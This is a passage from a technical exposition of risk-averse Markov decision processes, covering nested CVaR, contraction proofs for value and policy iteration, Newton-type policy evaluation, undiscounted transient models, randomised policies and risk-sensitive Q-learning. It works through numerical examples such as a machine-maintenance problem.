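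In 2015 Yinlam Chow and colleagues used this formula for optimisation by choosing the best action separately for each state and risk level, and several later papers adopted the method. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) proved that it can fail however finely one divides the risk levels. The paper's counterexample, restated here in costs with 100 added to each to avoid negative numbers, has $\alpha=0.5$ and two equally likely starting states. The first state offers a choice between a sure cost of 100 and a gamble that costs 150 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. The second state costs 90. Static CVaR is 100 with the sure cost and 114 with the gamble, and no randomised policy does better than 100, but the method returns 96.

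The decomposition is wrong because it lets the decision maker choose an action after seeing the worst-case weights $\zeta$, whereas the policy has to be fixed before those weights are determined. The gamble is better if the first state gets weight 1, because only its mean of 60 counts, but the sure cost is better if that weight is 0.4. For every weight, one of the two actions keeps the total at 96 or less, but neither action does so for all weights.

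The formula remains correct for evaluating a fixed policy, which may be why the mistake went unnoticed for so long. Chávez and Li repeat the correction in 2026, and the method based on accumulated cost does not have the problem. Hau and colleagues found a worse failure for entropic value-at-risk, a coherent measure whose envelope limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original probabilities. Its published decomposition gives wrong values even when the policy is fixed. Value-at-risk, which is not coherent, does have a correct decomposition by risk level. This is because, when restated in costs, the decomposition takes a minimum over levels instead of a maximum, and the order of two minimisations does not affect the result.

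## Why do value iteration and policy iteration reach the optimum?

Value iteration and policy iteration work for nested risk for the same reasons as for expected cost. The risk-averse Bellman operator preserves the order of value functions and multiplies the distance between any two of them by at most $\gamma$. Both properties require only two of the four axioms, monotonicity and translation equivariance. The practical difference is that policy iteration must solve nonlinear equations instead of linear ones to find the value of a fixed policy.

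### Two operators that shrink distances

Take an MDP with finitely many states and actions, and write $\rho_{s,a}(V)$ for the one-step risk of the next state's value $V(s')$ when $s'$ has distribution $P(\cdot|s,a)$. For a policy $\pi$ that picks one action per state, the risk-averse Bellman operator is

$$(T_\pi V)(s)=c(s,\pi(s))+\gamma\,\rho_{s,\pi(s)}(V).$$

It gives the risk-adjusted cost of following $\pi$ for one step and then facing a future worth $V$. The optimality operator chooses the best action for that one step:

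$$(TV)(s)=\min_a\big\{c(s,a)+\gamma\,\rho_{s,a}(V)\big\}.$$

Suppose that two value functions $V$ and $W$ differ by at most $d$ in every state. Then $V\le W+d$, and monotonicity gives $\rho_{s,a}(V)\le\rho_{s,a}(W+d)$, which equals $\rho_{s,a}(W)+d$ by translation equivariance. Multiplying by $\gamma$ and adding the immediate cost yields $T_\pi V\le T_\pi W+\gamma d$. The same holds with $V$ and $W$ exchanged, so $T_\pi V$ and $T_\pi W$ differ by at most $\gamma d$.

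The minimum over actions does no harm. Let $a$ be the best action in state $s$ when the future is worth $W$. The same action is available when the future is worth $V$, so

$$(TV)(s)\le c(s,a)+\gamma\rho_{s,a}(V)\le c(s,a)+\gamma\rho_{s,a}(W)+\gamma d=(TW)(s)+\gamma d,$$

and again the roles can be swapped. With $\|V\|$ for the largest absolute value of $V$ over all states, both operators therefore satisfy $\|TV-TW\|\le\gamma\|V-W\|$. Mathematicians call such a map a contraction.

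By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a contraction has exactly one fixed point, and applying the contraction repeatedly converges to it from any starting point. The fixed point of $T_\pi$ is $V^\pi$, the nested risk of following $\pi$ forever. The fixed point of $T$ is the function $V^*$ that solves the risk-averse Bellman equation, $V^*=TV^*$.

It remains to show that $V^*$ is the lowest attainable risk. For any policy $\pi$, $T$ minimises over actions while $T_\pi$ follows $\pi$, so $V^*=TV^*\le T_\pi V^*$. Because $T_\pi$ is monotone, applying it repeatedly to both sides gives $V^*\le T_\pi V^*\le T_\pi^2V^*\le\dots$. This sequence converges to $V^\pi$, so $V^*\le V^\pi$ and no policy does better than $V^*$. Let $\pi^*$ pick a minimising action in every state. Then $T_{\pi^*}V^*=TV^*=V^*$, so $V^*$ is the value of $\pi^*$, and $\pi^*$ is optimal from every starting state. A policy that changes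 its rule over time cannot do better either, because the same chain of inequalities holds with a different $T_\pi$ at each step.

None of this requires convexity or positive homogeneity. For general state spaces, Bäuerle and Glauner prove that if the costs are bounded, the contraction and the existence of an optimal stationary policy need only monotonicity, translation equivariance, $\rho(0)=0$ and a mild continuity condition. Nested value-at-risk and nested entropic risk therefore also have a Bellman equation, although neither measure is coherent. Shen, Stannat and Obermayer (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Control Processes*, drop convexity to model people who are cautious in some states and seek risk in others, such as gamblers who behave differently when they are winning. Their dynamic programming results cover both the discounted total and the long-run average of the risk, but the average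 needs extra stability conditions.

Coherence becomes useful when costs are unbounded, since the largest difference between two value functions may then be infinite. Bäuerle and Glauner divide the difference at each state $s$ by a function $b(s)$ that grows with the costs, and assume that the one-step risk of $b$ at the next state is at most $g\,b(s)$ for some constant $g$. The contraction factor becomes $g\gamma$, which must be below 1. Their proof uses the inequality $|\rho(X)-\rho(Y)|\le\rho(|X-Y|)$, which holds for coherent measures but can fail for other risk measures.

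### An opponent who reweights the transitions

For a coherent measure, the risk envelope turns $T_\pi$ into a worst case over linear operators:

$$(T_\pi V)(s)=c(s,\pi(s))+\gamma\max_{\xi\in\mathcal U_{s,\pi(s)}}\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,\pi(s))\,\xi(s')\,V(s').$$

In the robust reading of nested risk, an opponent chooses the weights $\xi$ after seeing the action. If the opponent always uses the same weights in the same state, the states form an ordinary Markov chain with reweighted transitions, and its expected discounted cost solves a linear system. $V^\pi$ is the largest of these expected costs. The weights $\xi^*$ that attain the maximum when $V=V^\pi$ give an expected cost of $V^\pi$. Under any other weights, the immediate cost plus the discounted expectation of $V^\pi$ is at most $V^\pi$, and iterating this bound shows that the expected discounted cost is also at most $V^\pi$.

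A robust MDP has the same equation, with the envelope representing uncertainty about the transition probabilities. If the envelope contains the constant weighting $\xi=1$, as it does for CVaR and the semideviation, the opponent can always leave the probabilities unchanged, so the nested risk is at least the expected cost.

### Value iteration on a machine that breaks

A small maintenance problem shows how far the two criteria can differ. A machine is either good or broken, $\gamma=0.9$, and the risk measure is CVaR at $\alpha=0.2$. In the good state, "run" costs nothing but breaks the machine with probability 0.1, while "maintain" costs 1 and keeps it good. The broken state costs 10 and returns to the good state.

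If the operator always runs the machine, the worst-case weights raise the probability of a breakdown from 0.1 to 0.5, as they did for the gamble $Z$ at the same level. With $G$ for good and $B$ for broken, the value solves

$$V(G)=0.9\,\big(0.5\,V(G)+0.5\,V(B)\big),\qquad V(B)=10+0.9\,V(G),$$

which gives $V(G)=4.5/0.145\approx31.03$ and $V(B)\approx37.93$. For the expected cost the breakdown probability stays at 0.1 and $V(G)$ is only $0.9/0.109\approx8.26$. Always maintaining involves no randomness, so its value from the good state is $1/(1-0.9)=10$ under both criteria.

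| Policy in the good state | Expected cost | Nested CVaR, $\alpha=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Always run | 8.26 | 31.03 |
| Always maintain | 10.00 | 10.00 |

Running is best on average, but maintaining is best under nested CVaR. The preference changes at a mild level of caution. If $q$ is the reweighted breakdown probability, running costs $9q/(0.1+0.09q)$, which passes 10 at $q\approx0.123$. CVaR reaches that probability at $\alpha=0.81$, so maintaining is already better when averaging over the worst 80% of outcomes.

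Value iteration applies $T$ repeatedly, here starting from $V_0=0$. After one sweep, $V_1(G)=0$ and $V_1(B)=10$. In the second sweep, running gives $0.9\cdot0.5\cdot10=4.5$ and maintaining gives 1, so $V_2(G)=1$. Maintaining also gives the lower value in every later sweep, and $V_k(G)$ rises through 1.9 and 2.71 towards 10. The error after sweep $k$ is $10\cdot0.9^{k-1}$, so it takes 67 sweeps to bring it below 0.01.

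The user of the algorithm does not know $V^*$ but can still bound the error, because the contraction property implies

$$\|V_k-V^*\|\le\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\|V_k-V_{k-1}\|.$$

In the machine example, the two sides are equal from the second sweep on. The policy also settles long before the values do. Maintaining, the optimal action, already scores lowest under the values from the first sweep, and the remaining 66 sweeps only refine them. This eventually happens in every finite MDP, because the lowest-scoring action in each state is optimal once the error in the values is small compared with the gap between the best and second-best actions.

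Value iteration can converge slowly when the discount factor is near 1. Reducing the initial error to 1% takes at most 44 sweeps when $\gamma=0.9$, 459 when $\gamma=0.99$ and about 4,600 when $\gamma=0.999$. Risk aversion adds little work to each sweep, since for CVaR the program only has to sort the possible next states by value to find the worst-case weights.

### Policy iteration

Policy iteration takes longer steps. It starts from any policy $\pi_0$ and repeats two operations.

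1. Evaluation: find the value $V_k$ of the current policy $\pi_k$ by solving $V_k=T_{\pi_k}V_k$.
2. Improvement: in every state, let $\pi_{k+1}$ choose an action that minimises $c(s,a)+\gamma\,\rho_{s,a}(V_k)$, and keep the old action if it is among the minimisers.

The algorithm stops when the improvement step changes nothing. In the machine example, suppose the initial policy is to always run the machine. Evaluation gives 31.03 for the good state. In the improvement step, running gives 31.03 and maintaining gives only $1+0.9\cdot31.03\approx28.93$, so the policy switches to maintaining. The next evaluation gives 10 for the good state and 19 for the broken one. With these values, running gives $0.9\,(0.5\cdot10+0.5\cdot19)=13.05$, more than the current 10, so the policy stays the same and the algorithm stops at the exact solution after one improvement.

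The score of 28.93 greatly understates the benefit of the switch, since it assumes that the operator maintains the machine once and then runs it forever. The proof that policy iteration works rests on this point: a policy that looks better for a single step is at least as good when followed for good. By the choice of $\pi_{k+1}$,

$$T_{\pi_{k+1}}V_k=TV_k\le T_{\pi_k}V_k=V_k.$$

Applying the monotone operator $T_{\pi_{k+1}}$ to both ends once more gives $T_{\pi_{k+1}}^2V_k\le T_{\pi_{k+1}}V_k$, and further applications continue the descent. The sequence converges to the value of the new policy, so

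$$V_{k+1}\le TV_k\le V_k.$$

The values therefore never rise. Since $V_{k+1}\le TV_k$, we have $0\le V_{k+1}-V^*\le TV_k-TV^*$, and the contraction property bounds the right-hand side by $\gamma\|V_k-V^*\|$. Each round of policy iteration thus brings the values at least as close to $V^*$ as one sweep of value iteration from the same point. If no state improves, then $TV_k=V_k$, so $V_k=V^*$. Otherwise the new policy is strictly better in some state, and no earlier policy can return because the values never rise. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, so the algorithm ends at an optimal one.

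This argument does not require the risk measure to be an expectation. *Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models* (Çavuş and Ruszczyński, 2012) uses the decreasing sequence $V_k$ to prove that the Bellman equation has a solution in models without discounting, where the contraction argument above does not apply.

### Evaluating a policy is now the hard part

For the expected cost, the evaluation step solves the linear system $V=c_\pi+\gamma P_\pi V$, where $P_\pi$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under $\pi$ and $c_\pi$ the vector of costs. Under a risk measure the weights depend on which next states are bad, and that depends on the unknown $V$. For the machine that always runs, the full equation is

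$$V(G)=0.9\,\max\big\{V(G),\;0.5\,V(G)+0.5\,V(B)\big\},$$

since the opponent would keep the machine good if good were the more expensive state. The right-hand side has a kink at $V(G)=V(B)$. With many states there is a kink wherever two next states change places in the ranking, so the ordinary Newton method, which needs a derivative everywhere, does not apply directly.

A nonsmooth version does. Çavuş and Ruszczyński, in *Computational Methods for Risk-Averse Undiscounted Transient Markov Models*, propose it for policy evaluation and prove that it converges. In the discounted setting each iteration has two parts. Given a guess $V^{(j)}$, one finds the worst-case weights $\xi^{(j)}$ in every state. One then holds these weights fixed and solves the linear system

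$$V^{(j+1)}=c_\pi+\gamma P_{\pi,\xi^{(j)}}V^{(j+1)},$$

where $P_{\pi,\xi}$ contains the reweighted transition probabilities. If the worst-case weights at the new point are the same as before, the new point solves the nonlinear equation.

For example, evaluation of the policy that always runs can start from its values under the expected cost, which are 8.26 for the good state and 17.43 for the broken one. The broken state is worse, so the weights set the breakdown probability to 0.5. Solving the linear system then gives 31.03 and 37.93. The broken state is still worse, so the weights do not change and the evaluation is finished after one linear solve.

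This inner iteration is policy iteration for the opponent, with weights in place of actions and a maximum in place of a minimum. Reversing the inequalities in the proof of monotone descent shows that the values rise from $V^{(1)}$ on and never exceed $V^\pi$. A coherent measure is convex in $V$, so the linear function that touches it at the current guess lies below it everywhere, and a Newton step cannot overshoot $V^\pi$. CVaR has only finitely many extreme weightings in a finite MDP, so the iteration ends after finitely many steps. For the second-order semideviation, which has infinitely many, the iteration converges to the solution but may not reach it in finitely many steps.

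Çavuş and Ruszczyński also evaluate a policy by convex programming. $V^\pi$ is the smallest function that satisfies $V\ge T_\pi V$, and for a convex risk measure the functions that satisfy this inequality form a convex set, so minimising the sum of the values over that set gives $V^\pi$. For CVaR, Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula turns the problem into a linear program, with one extra variable per state for the threshold $t$ and one per possible transition for the excess above it.

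Finding the optimal policy by the same method is harder. For the expected cost, $V^*$ is the largest function with $V(s)\le c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V(s')$ for all states and actions, so it can be found by linear programming, a standard alternative to policy iteration. With risk, the right-hand side becomes a convex function of $V$, so the set of functions that satisfy the inequality need not be convex, and the linear program has no direct counterpart. Policy iteration avoids this problem by fixing the actions before each evaluation.

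### Policy iteration as a Newton method

The outer loop of policy iteration is also a Newton method. Newton's method solves an equation $F(V)=0$ by replacing $F$ with a linear approximation at the current guess and moving to the point where the approximation is zero. The Bellman equation has this form with $F(V)=V-TV$. For the expected cost, $T$ is a minimum of linear functions. The greedy policy corresponds to the linear piece that is active at $V_k$, and solving for that policy's value is exactly a Newton step. Semismooth Newton methods extend this to functions with kinks, provided the linear approximations become accurate enough near the solution.

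With a coherent risk measure, $T$ is a minimum over actions of a maximum over weights. How much of this structure an algorithm holds fixed at each step determines what we can prove about the algorithm.

Policy iteration fixes only the actions during evaluation and still solves the maximisation over weights exactly, and the argument above guarantees convergence from any start. The Newton view also explains why it can converge faster than the worst-case factor $\gamma$. With finitely many actions, the greedy policy is already optimal once the values are close enough to the solution, and the next evaluation returns $V^*$. This happens after finitely many rounds. With a continuum of actions, suitable smoothness conditions give superlinear convergence, meaning that the ratio of each error to the previous one tends to zero.

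Optimistic policy iteration also keeps the actions fixed, but avoids solving the nonlinear system. It applies $T_{\pi_{k+1}}$ to the current values a fixed number of times $m$, then improves the policy again. With $m=1$ this is value iteration, and as $m$ grows it approaches policy iteration. It also converges from any starting function. If the starting function satisfies $TV_0\le V_0$, for example because $V_0$ is the highest cost divided by $1-\gamma$ in every state, the values fall monotonically and the error is multiplied by at most $\gamma$ each round. The method saves work when there are many actions, because each of the $m-1$ extra sweeps computes the risk of only one action per state.

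The Newton step that requires the least computation fixes both the actions and the weights. It uses the greedy action in each state and the worst-case weights for that action at the current values, then solves one linear system. This method converges superlinearly near the solution, and for CVaR in a finite MDP it typically reaches the solution exactly, but it can fail far from the solution.

A two-state problem makes the failure visible. Let $\gamma=0.9$ and $\alpha=0.2$. State $y$ costs 1 per step forever, so it is worth 10. In state $x$ the decision maker can "stay", at a cost of 1.8, or "leave" at no cost. Leaving succeeds only half the time: the system moves to $y$ or remains in $x$ with equal probability. CVaR at level 0.2 looks only at the worse of the two, so the value of $x$ satisfies

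$$V(x)=\min\big\{1.8+0.9\,V(x),\;0.9\,\max\{V(x),10\}\big\}.$$

The solution is $V(x)=9$, and the optimal action is "leave". Suppose the method starts from the policy that always stays, which has value 18. The worst next state after leaving is $x$ itself, because 18 exceeds 10, so leaving scores $0.9\cdot18=16.2$. This is lower than 18, so "leave" is the greedy action. With this action and these weights frozen, the linear equation is $V(x)=0.9\,V(x)$, whose solution is 0. At $V(x)=0$, leaving scores 9 and staying scores 1.8, so "stay" is greedy, and solving its linear equation gives 18 again. The method therefore alternates between 0 and 18 forever.

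Policy iteration from the same start reaches the optimum in one improvement. It also switches to "leave", but then lets the opponent respond to the new policy. Once the decision maker leaves, $x$ has a lower value than $y$, so the worst case is to end up in $y$, and the value is $0.9\cdot10=9$. The single linear solve fails because it combines the new action with weights that were the worst case only for the old values. If the starting guess for $x$ lies between 8 and 10, both the action and the weights are right, and the solve gives 9.

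A simple safeguard restores global convergence. The quantity $\|V-TV\|$ measures how far $V$ is from satisfying the Bellman equation, and one sweep of value iteration always reduces it to at most $\gamma$ times its previous value. An algorithm can accept the Newton step only if it achieves the same reduction, and do a sweep of value iteration otherwise. In the example, $\|V-TV\|$ is 1.8 at both 0 and 18, so the algorithm rejects the jump between them. Six sweeps bring the value down from 18 to about 9.57, and from there the Newton step leads to 9.

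### Problems without discounting

Many problems have a natural end and no reason to discount, such as driving to a destination or selling a house. The classical theory handles them if the model is transient, meaning the system reaches an absorbing state with no further costs in finite expected time, but this condition is not enough under nested risk.

Çavuş and Ruszczyński give a two-state example. State 1 costs 1 per step, and at each step the system moves to the absorbing state with probability 1/2, so the expected total cost is 2. Under nested CVaR the value would have to satisfy $J=1+\rho(J')$, where $J'$ is $J$ or 0 with equal probability. For $\alpha\le1/2$ the worst fraction of outcomes contains only the outcome $J$, and the equation becomes $J=1+J$, which has no finite solution. For $\alpha>1/2$ the solution is

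$$J=\frac{2\alpha}{2\alpha-1},$$

which is 2.25 at $\alpha=0.9$ and 6 at $\alpha=0.6$. With the first-order semideviation instead, the value is $4/(2-\kappa)$, at most 4 over the whole range of $\kappa$ for which the measure is coherent.

The difference comes from how much the opponent can change the transition probabilities. CVaR at level 1/2 lets the opponent double the probability of staying in state 1 from 1/2 to 1 and so keep the system there forever. The semideviation with $\kappa=1$ allows a probability of at most 3/4. Çavuş and Ruszczyński turn this into a general condition. They call a model risk-transient if the expected total number of visits to non-absorbing states has a common bound for all weights in the envelope, even if the opponent changes the weights at every step. (For infinite state spaces they count the visits with a weight function, much as Bäuerle and Glauner do for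 unbounded costs.) A model is uniformly risk-transient if one bound holds for all policies.

Under this uniform condition and some continuity assumptions, they prove that the Bellman equation with $\gamma=1$ characterises the optimal value and that a deterministic stationary policy attains it. Value iteration started from zero also converges if the costs are non-negative. Their paper on computational methods analyses value iteration and policy iteration for these models and illustrates them on a credit-limit problem.

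For finitely many states, the condition restores the contraction if the distance between value functions is measured relative to a weight $w$. Let $w(s)$ be the largest expected time to absorption from $s$ under any policy and opponent. Each step takes one unit of time, so the reweighted average of $w$ at the next state is at most $w(s)-1$. The Bellman operator therefore multiplies the weighted distance by at most $1-1/\max_s w(s)$. In the two-state example with $\alpha=0.6$, the longest expected time is 6 and the factor is 5/6. As $\alpha$ falls towards 1/2, where the value becomes infinite, the factor approaches 1 and value iteration becomes arbitrarily slow.

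Çavuş and Ruszczyński also solve a selling problem by hand. A seller receives a random offer $S$ in each period, may keep the best offer so far, and pays $c_0$ for each period of waiting. For the expected cost, the seller should accept any offer of at least $x$, where $x$ solves $\mathbb{E}[(S-x)_+]=c_0$, so that the expected gain from one more offer just covers the wait. The risk-averse rule has the same form with the least favourable distribution in the envelope in place of the true one:

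$$\min_{\mu}\;\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(S-x)_+\big]=c_0.$$

The threshold is never higher than before if the envelope contains the true distribution. Suppose offers are 10 or 20 with equal probability and waiting costs 1. A seller who holds an offer of 10 should wait, because one more draw gains 5 on average, which is more than the cost of waiting. With CVaR at $\alpha=0.5$, the least favourable distribution gives 20 zero probability, so the seller takes the 10.

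### When a randomised policy does better

The optimality proof covered only policies that pick one action per state. Randomising between actions cannot lower the expected cost, because a randomised action's expected cost is an average over the actions it mixes, and an average is never below its smallest member. Under a risk measure, whether randomising can help depends on whether the policy's own randomness counts as risk.

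If the randomization over actions stays outside the risk measure, the decision maker computes the risk of each action separately and takes the ordinary expectation of the results. The averaging argument then applies unchanged, and a deterministic policy is optimal. If the randomization goes inside, the risk measure applies to the joint distribution of the action and the next state, and the result is no longer linear in the action probabilities.

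Çavuş and Ruszczyński prove that a deterministic policy is still enough for CVaR. CVaR is a minimum over a threshold $t$, and a randomised action must use the same threshold for every action in the mixture. Separate thresholds could only lower the result, so the CVaR of the mixture is at least the average of the separate CVaRs, and hence at least the smallest. In the machine example, at the optimal values of 10 and 19, maintaining scores 10 and running scores 13.05. A fair coin flip between them scores 11.53 with the coin outside the risk measure and 11.78 with the coin inside.

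With the semideviation, however, a randomized policy can be better than every deterministic one, as their model of an organ transplant shows. Each month a patient can wait, with a 0.118% chance of dying, or have a transplant, with a 9.218% chance of dying in the operation and a longer life afterwards. (The figures are illustrative, not medical data.) The objective counts each month of life as a cost of $-1$. In expectation, waiting forever is better. With the first-order semideviation and $\kappa=1$, the best deterministic policy is an immediate transplant, worth about 424.7 risk-adjusted months, against 424.0 for waiting. The best policy overall randomizes each month, choosing the transplant with probability 0.0127, and is worth about 427.6 months.

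Çavuş and Ruszczyński explain that the lottery dilutes the danger of the operation over a long waiting time. This may not be a reason to draw lots, because a patient whose number comes up faces the same 9.2% risk as someone who chose the operation outright. The benefit exists only when the risk is assessed before the draw.

The Bellman equation still holds when the risk measure also covers the random choice of action. The same contraction proof works with the minimum taken over action probabilities instead of single actions, and with finitely many actions an optimal stationary policy still exists. However, the improvement step must now minimise a nonlinear function over all probability distributions on the actions in every state, instead of comparing a few numbers.

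## Does Q-learning converge when risk must be estimated from samples?

Q-learning can converge to the correct values under nested risk, but applying the one-step risk measure to each observed transition doesn't achieve this. For an expectile, weighting positive and negative errors differently is enough. For CVaR, the algorithm must store a second number for every state and action, and the sound convergence theorems cover only a finite horizon or a fixed policy.

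### The bias of a small sample

Unlike policy iteration, Q-learning runs without the transition probabilities and uses one sampled next state $s'$ at a time. This works for the expected cost because the observed target $c(s,a)+\gamma\min_{a'}Q(s',a')$ equals the right-hand side of the Bellman equation on average, and small steps average out the noise.

The same procedure fails with CVaR. The CVaR of a single observed value is that value at every level $\alpha$, so the "risk-averse" update is identical to ordinary Q-learning. In the machine example, where $\alpha=0.2$, the algorithm learns to run the machine because it estimates the value of that policy as 8.26, which is lower than the cost of 10 for always maintaining. The policy's nested risk is actually 31.03.

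Drawing several next states for each update reduces the bias but does not remove it. With two samples, the worse one makes up the entire worst fifth, so the estimate is the larger of the two values. At least one of the two is a breakdown with probability $1-0.9^2=0.19$, so the broken state gets an average weight of 0.19 instead of 0.5. The table gives the weights for larger samples and the value a learner would assign to always running the machine.

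| Next states sampled per update | Average weight on a breakdown | Learned value of always running |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 8.26 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 14.60 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 23.64 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 27.72 |
| 16 | 0.48 | 30.01 |
| Exact CVaR | 0.50 | 31.03 |

Two samples are enough to make maintenance look better here only because it costs just 1 per step. If it cost 2, always maintaining would have a value of 20, and the learner with two samples would still run the machine.

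CVaR estimated from a sample is too low on average. The true CVaR is the minimum over a threshold $t$ of an expected cost, while the estimate uses the $t$ that minimizes the average cost in that sample. The average of these minima across samples is at most the minimum of the average, which is the true CVaR. More updates don't correct this, because every update is biased in the same direction.

### A one-sample rule for expectiles

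The way out is to look for an equation that contains only an ordinary expectation and has the risk as its solution. Elicitable measures provide one: setting the derivative of their expected loss to zero. For the expectile at level $\tau$, the risk $y$ of a random cost $X$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[u(X-y)\big]=0,\qquad u(x)=\begin{cases}\tau x & \text{if } x\ge0,\\ (1-\tau)x & \text{if } x<0.\end{cases}$$

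A single sample of $X$ gives an unbiased estimate of the left-hand side. The Q-learning rule therefore becomes

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\eta\,u(\delta),\qquad \delta=c(s,a)+\gamma\min_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\delta$ is the usual temporal-difference error, the gap between the new target and the old estimate. At $\tau=1/2$ this is ordinary Q-learning with half the step size. At $\tau=0.9$, an unpleasant surprise moves the estimate nine times as far as a pleasant surprise of the same size.

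The machine example shows that the rule settles in the right place. Suppose that the learner already has the optimal values, 10 for the good state and 19 for the broken one. Running the machine then gives a target of 17.1 if it breaks and 9 if it does not. At $\tau=0.9$, the average push on the estimate $y=Q(\text{good},\text{run})$ is

$$0.1\cdot0.9\,(17.1-y)-0.9\cdot0.1\,(y-9),$$

which is zero at $y=13.05$. As with the gamble $Z$, this matches the CVaR at $\alpha=0.2$.

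Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2013), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, prove convergence for a larger family of risk measures, which they developed partly to model how people learn to invest. They replace the piecewise-linear $u$ with any continuous, strictly increasing function and define the risk of $X$ as the number $y$ that solves $\mathbb{E}[u(X-y)]=x_0$ for a chosen constant $x_0$. This measure is known in finance as a utility-based shortfall. The learning rule is the one above with $u(\delta)-x_0$ in place of $u(\delta)$.

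Their theorem covers the optimal values, not only the values of a given policy. In a finite MDP, $Q$ converges to $Q^*$ with probability 1 if the slope of $u$ between any two points lies between two positive constants $\varepsilon$ and $L$, and the step sizes satisfy the standard conditions explained below. For the expectile, the slopes are $\tau$ and $1-\tau$, so the slope condition holds for every $\tau$ strictly between 0 and 1.

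An exponential $u$, which gives the entropic risk measure, violates the slope condition because its slope approaches zero in one direction and grows without bound in the other. Shen and colleagues therefore modify the function where it is too steep or too flat. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) relaxes the assumptions on $u$ for bounded rewards and shows convergence by the same proof.

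Q-learning for the entropic risk of the total cost avoids the problem of estimating a nested coherent measure, because the exponential turns this static objective into an expectation, which single samples can estimate without bias. Entropic value-at-risk also avoids the problem, because it reduces to a search over entropic risks with different parameters $\beta$.

### Why the estimates converge

The step sizes must satisfy two conditions for every state-action pair:

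$$\sum_t\eta_t(s,a)=\infty,\qquad \sum_t\eta_t(s,a)^2<\infty.$$

The first condition ensures that the steps can move an estimate any distance, so a bad initial guess does not matter in the end. The second limits the total variance of the noise, so the estimates eventually stop fluctuating. A step size of $1/n$ at the $n$-th visit to a pair satisfies both conditions. A constant step size violates the second, and $1/n^2$ violates the first.

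The proof treats each update as a noisy application of a contraction. Luo and Delage write it out for the expectile of a fixed policy, and with a minimum over the next action it also works for the optimal values. Choose a constant $\ell\le1/L$ and define

$$(HQ)(s,a)=Q(s,a)+\ell\,\mathbb{E}\big[u(\delta)\big].$$

The expectation here is over the next state. At a fixed point of $H$ we have $\mathbb{E}[u(\delta)]=0$ for every pair, which is the risk-averse Bellman equation. With $\beta=\eta/\ell$, the learning rule is

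$$Q\leftarrow(1-\beta)\,Q+\beta\,(HQ+w),$$

where $w$ is noise with mean zero.

To see that $H$ is a contraction, take two functions $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ that differ by at most $d$ at every pair. Their minima over the next action, $V_1$ and $V_2$, also differ by at most $d$. For each possible next state, $u(\delta_1)-u(\delta_2)=m\,(\delta_1-\delta_2)$ for some slope $m$ between $\varepsilon$ and $L$. Therefore

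$$HQ_1-HQ_2=\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\ell m)(Q_1-Q_2)+\ell m\gamma\,(V_1-V_2)\big].$$

Both coefficients are non-negative and sum to $1-\ell m(1-\gamma)$, so the difference is at most $\big(1-\ell\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\big)\,d$.

The rest follows from a standard theorem of stochastic approximation, the study of algorithms that solve equations from noisy measurements. Suppose that from some time on, every estimate is within $D$ of its correct value. By the contraction, the average target of every update is then within $kD$ of the correct value, for a fixed $k<1$. As the noise averages out and the old estimate loses its weight, every estimate eventually comes within a distance only slightly larger than $kD$ of its correct value. Repeating the argument from this smaller distance shows that the errors shrink to zero. The theorem also requires that the variance of the noise grow no faster than the square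 of the largest estimate, which holds for bounded costs. It doesn't require assuming that the estimates stay bounded, because the contraction guarantees it.

Strong risk aversion makes the contraction weaker. At $\tau=0.9$ and $\gamma=0.9$ the factor is about 0.99, compared with 0.9 for the expected cost, and it approaches 1 as $\tau$ does. The exact Bellman operator still has a factor of 0.9, so the slowdown comes from the learning rule, which makes only small updates when costs are lower than expected.

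The first step-size condition requires the learner to try every action in every state infinitely often, because an estimate changes only when the learner visits its state-action pair, and the steps for that pair must add up to infinity. In the machine example, a learner that always maintains never sees a breakdown, so it cannot find out how bad running the machine is. It has to keep running the machine occasionally, even though it should eventually prefer not to. Shen and colleagues prove that a softmax rule, which chooses actions with a lower estimated risk more often but never excludes any, visits every state infinitely often under technical conditions on the transitions. The theorem guarantees correct estimates in the long run but does not limit the losses from this exploration.

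### CVaR needs a second number

No one-sample rule of the form $y\leftarrow y+\eta f(X,y)$ can settle at the CVaR of $X$ for every distribution. Such a rule would need $\mathbb{E}[f(X,y)]=0$ when $y$ is the CVaR and nowhere else. Let $\alpha=0.5$ and compare a certain cost of 1 with a gamble that costs 2 with probability 0.25 and nothing otherwise. Both have a CVaR of 1, so $\mathbb{E}[f(X,1)]=0$ for both. If a fair coin decides between them, $\mathbb{E}[f(X,1)]$ is still 0, and the rule would again settle at 1. But the combined cost is 2 with probability 0.125 and 1 with probability 0.5, so its CVaR is $(0.125\cdot2+0.375\cdot1)/0.5=1.25$. The same argument shows that CVaR is not elicitable, meaning that no expected loss has CVaR as its minimiser.

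CVaR and value-at-risk are, however, jointly elicitable, which means that a single expected loss has the pair as its minimiser. A learner can therefore store a threshold $q(s,a)$ next to each $Q(s,a)$. Write $X$ for the observed target, $c(s,a)+\gamma\min_{a'}Q(s',a')$. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula suggests the two updates

$$q(s,a)\leftarrow q(s,a)+\zeta\,\big(\mathbf 1\{X>q(s,a)\}-\alpha\big),$$

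$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\eta\,\Big(q(s,a)+\tfrac1\alpha\big(X-q(s,a)\big)_+-Q(s,a)\Big).$$

$\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The threshold rises by $(1-\alpha)\zeta$ when the target exceeds it and falls by $\alpha\zeta$ otherwise, so its average change is zero when the target exceeds it with probability $\alpha$. The update for $Q$ is then an ordinary average.

In the machine example, if the next states again have their correct values of 10 and 19, the target after running the machine is 17.1 with probability 0.1 and 9 otherwise. For $\alpha=0.2$, the threshold drifts up when it is below 9 and down when it is between 9 and 17.1, so it settles at 9. With this threshold, $Q$ averages a quantity that is 9 after an ordinary step and $9+5\cdot8.1=49.5$ after a breakdown. The mean of this quantity is 13.05, the correct value.

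The remaining step is to prove that the two estimates converge together. The threshold depends on the values of later states, which depend on their own thresholds, and all of these estimates are wrong at first.

### Optimal values over a finite horizon

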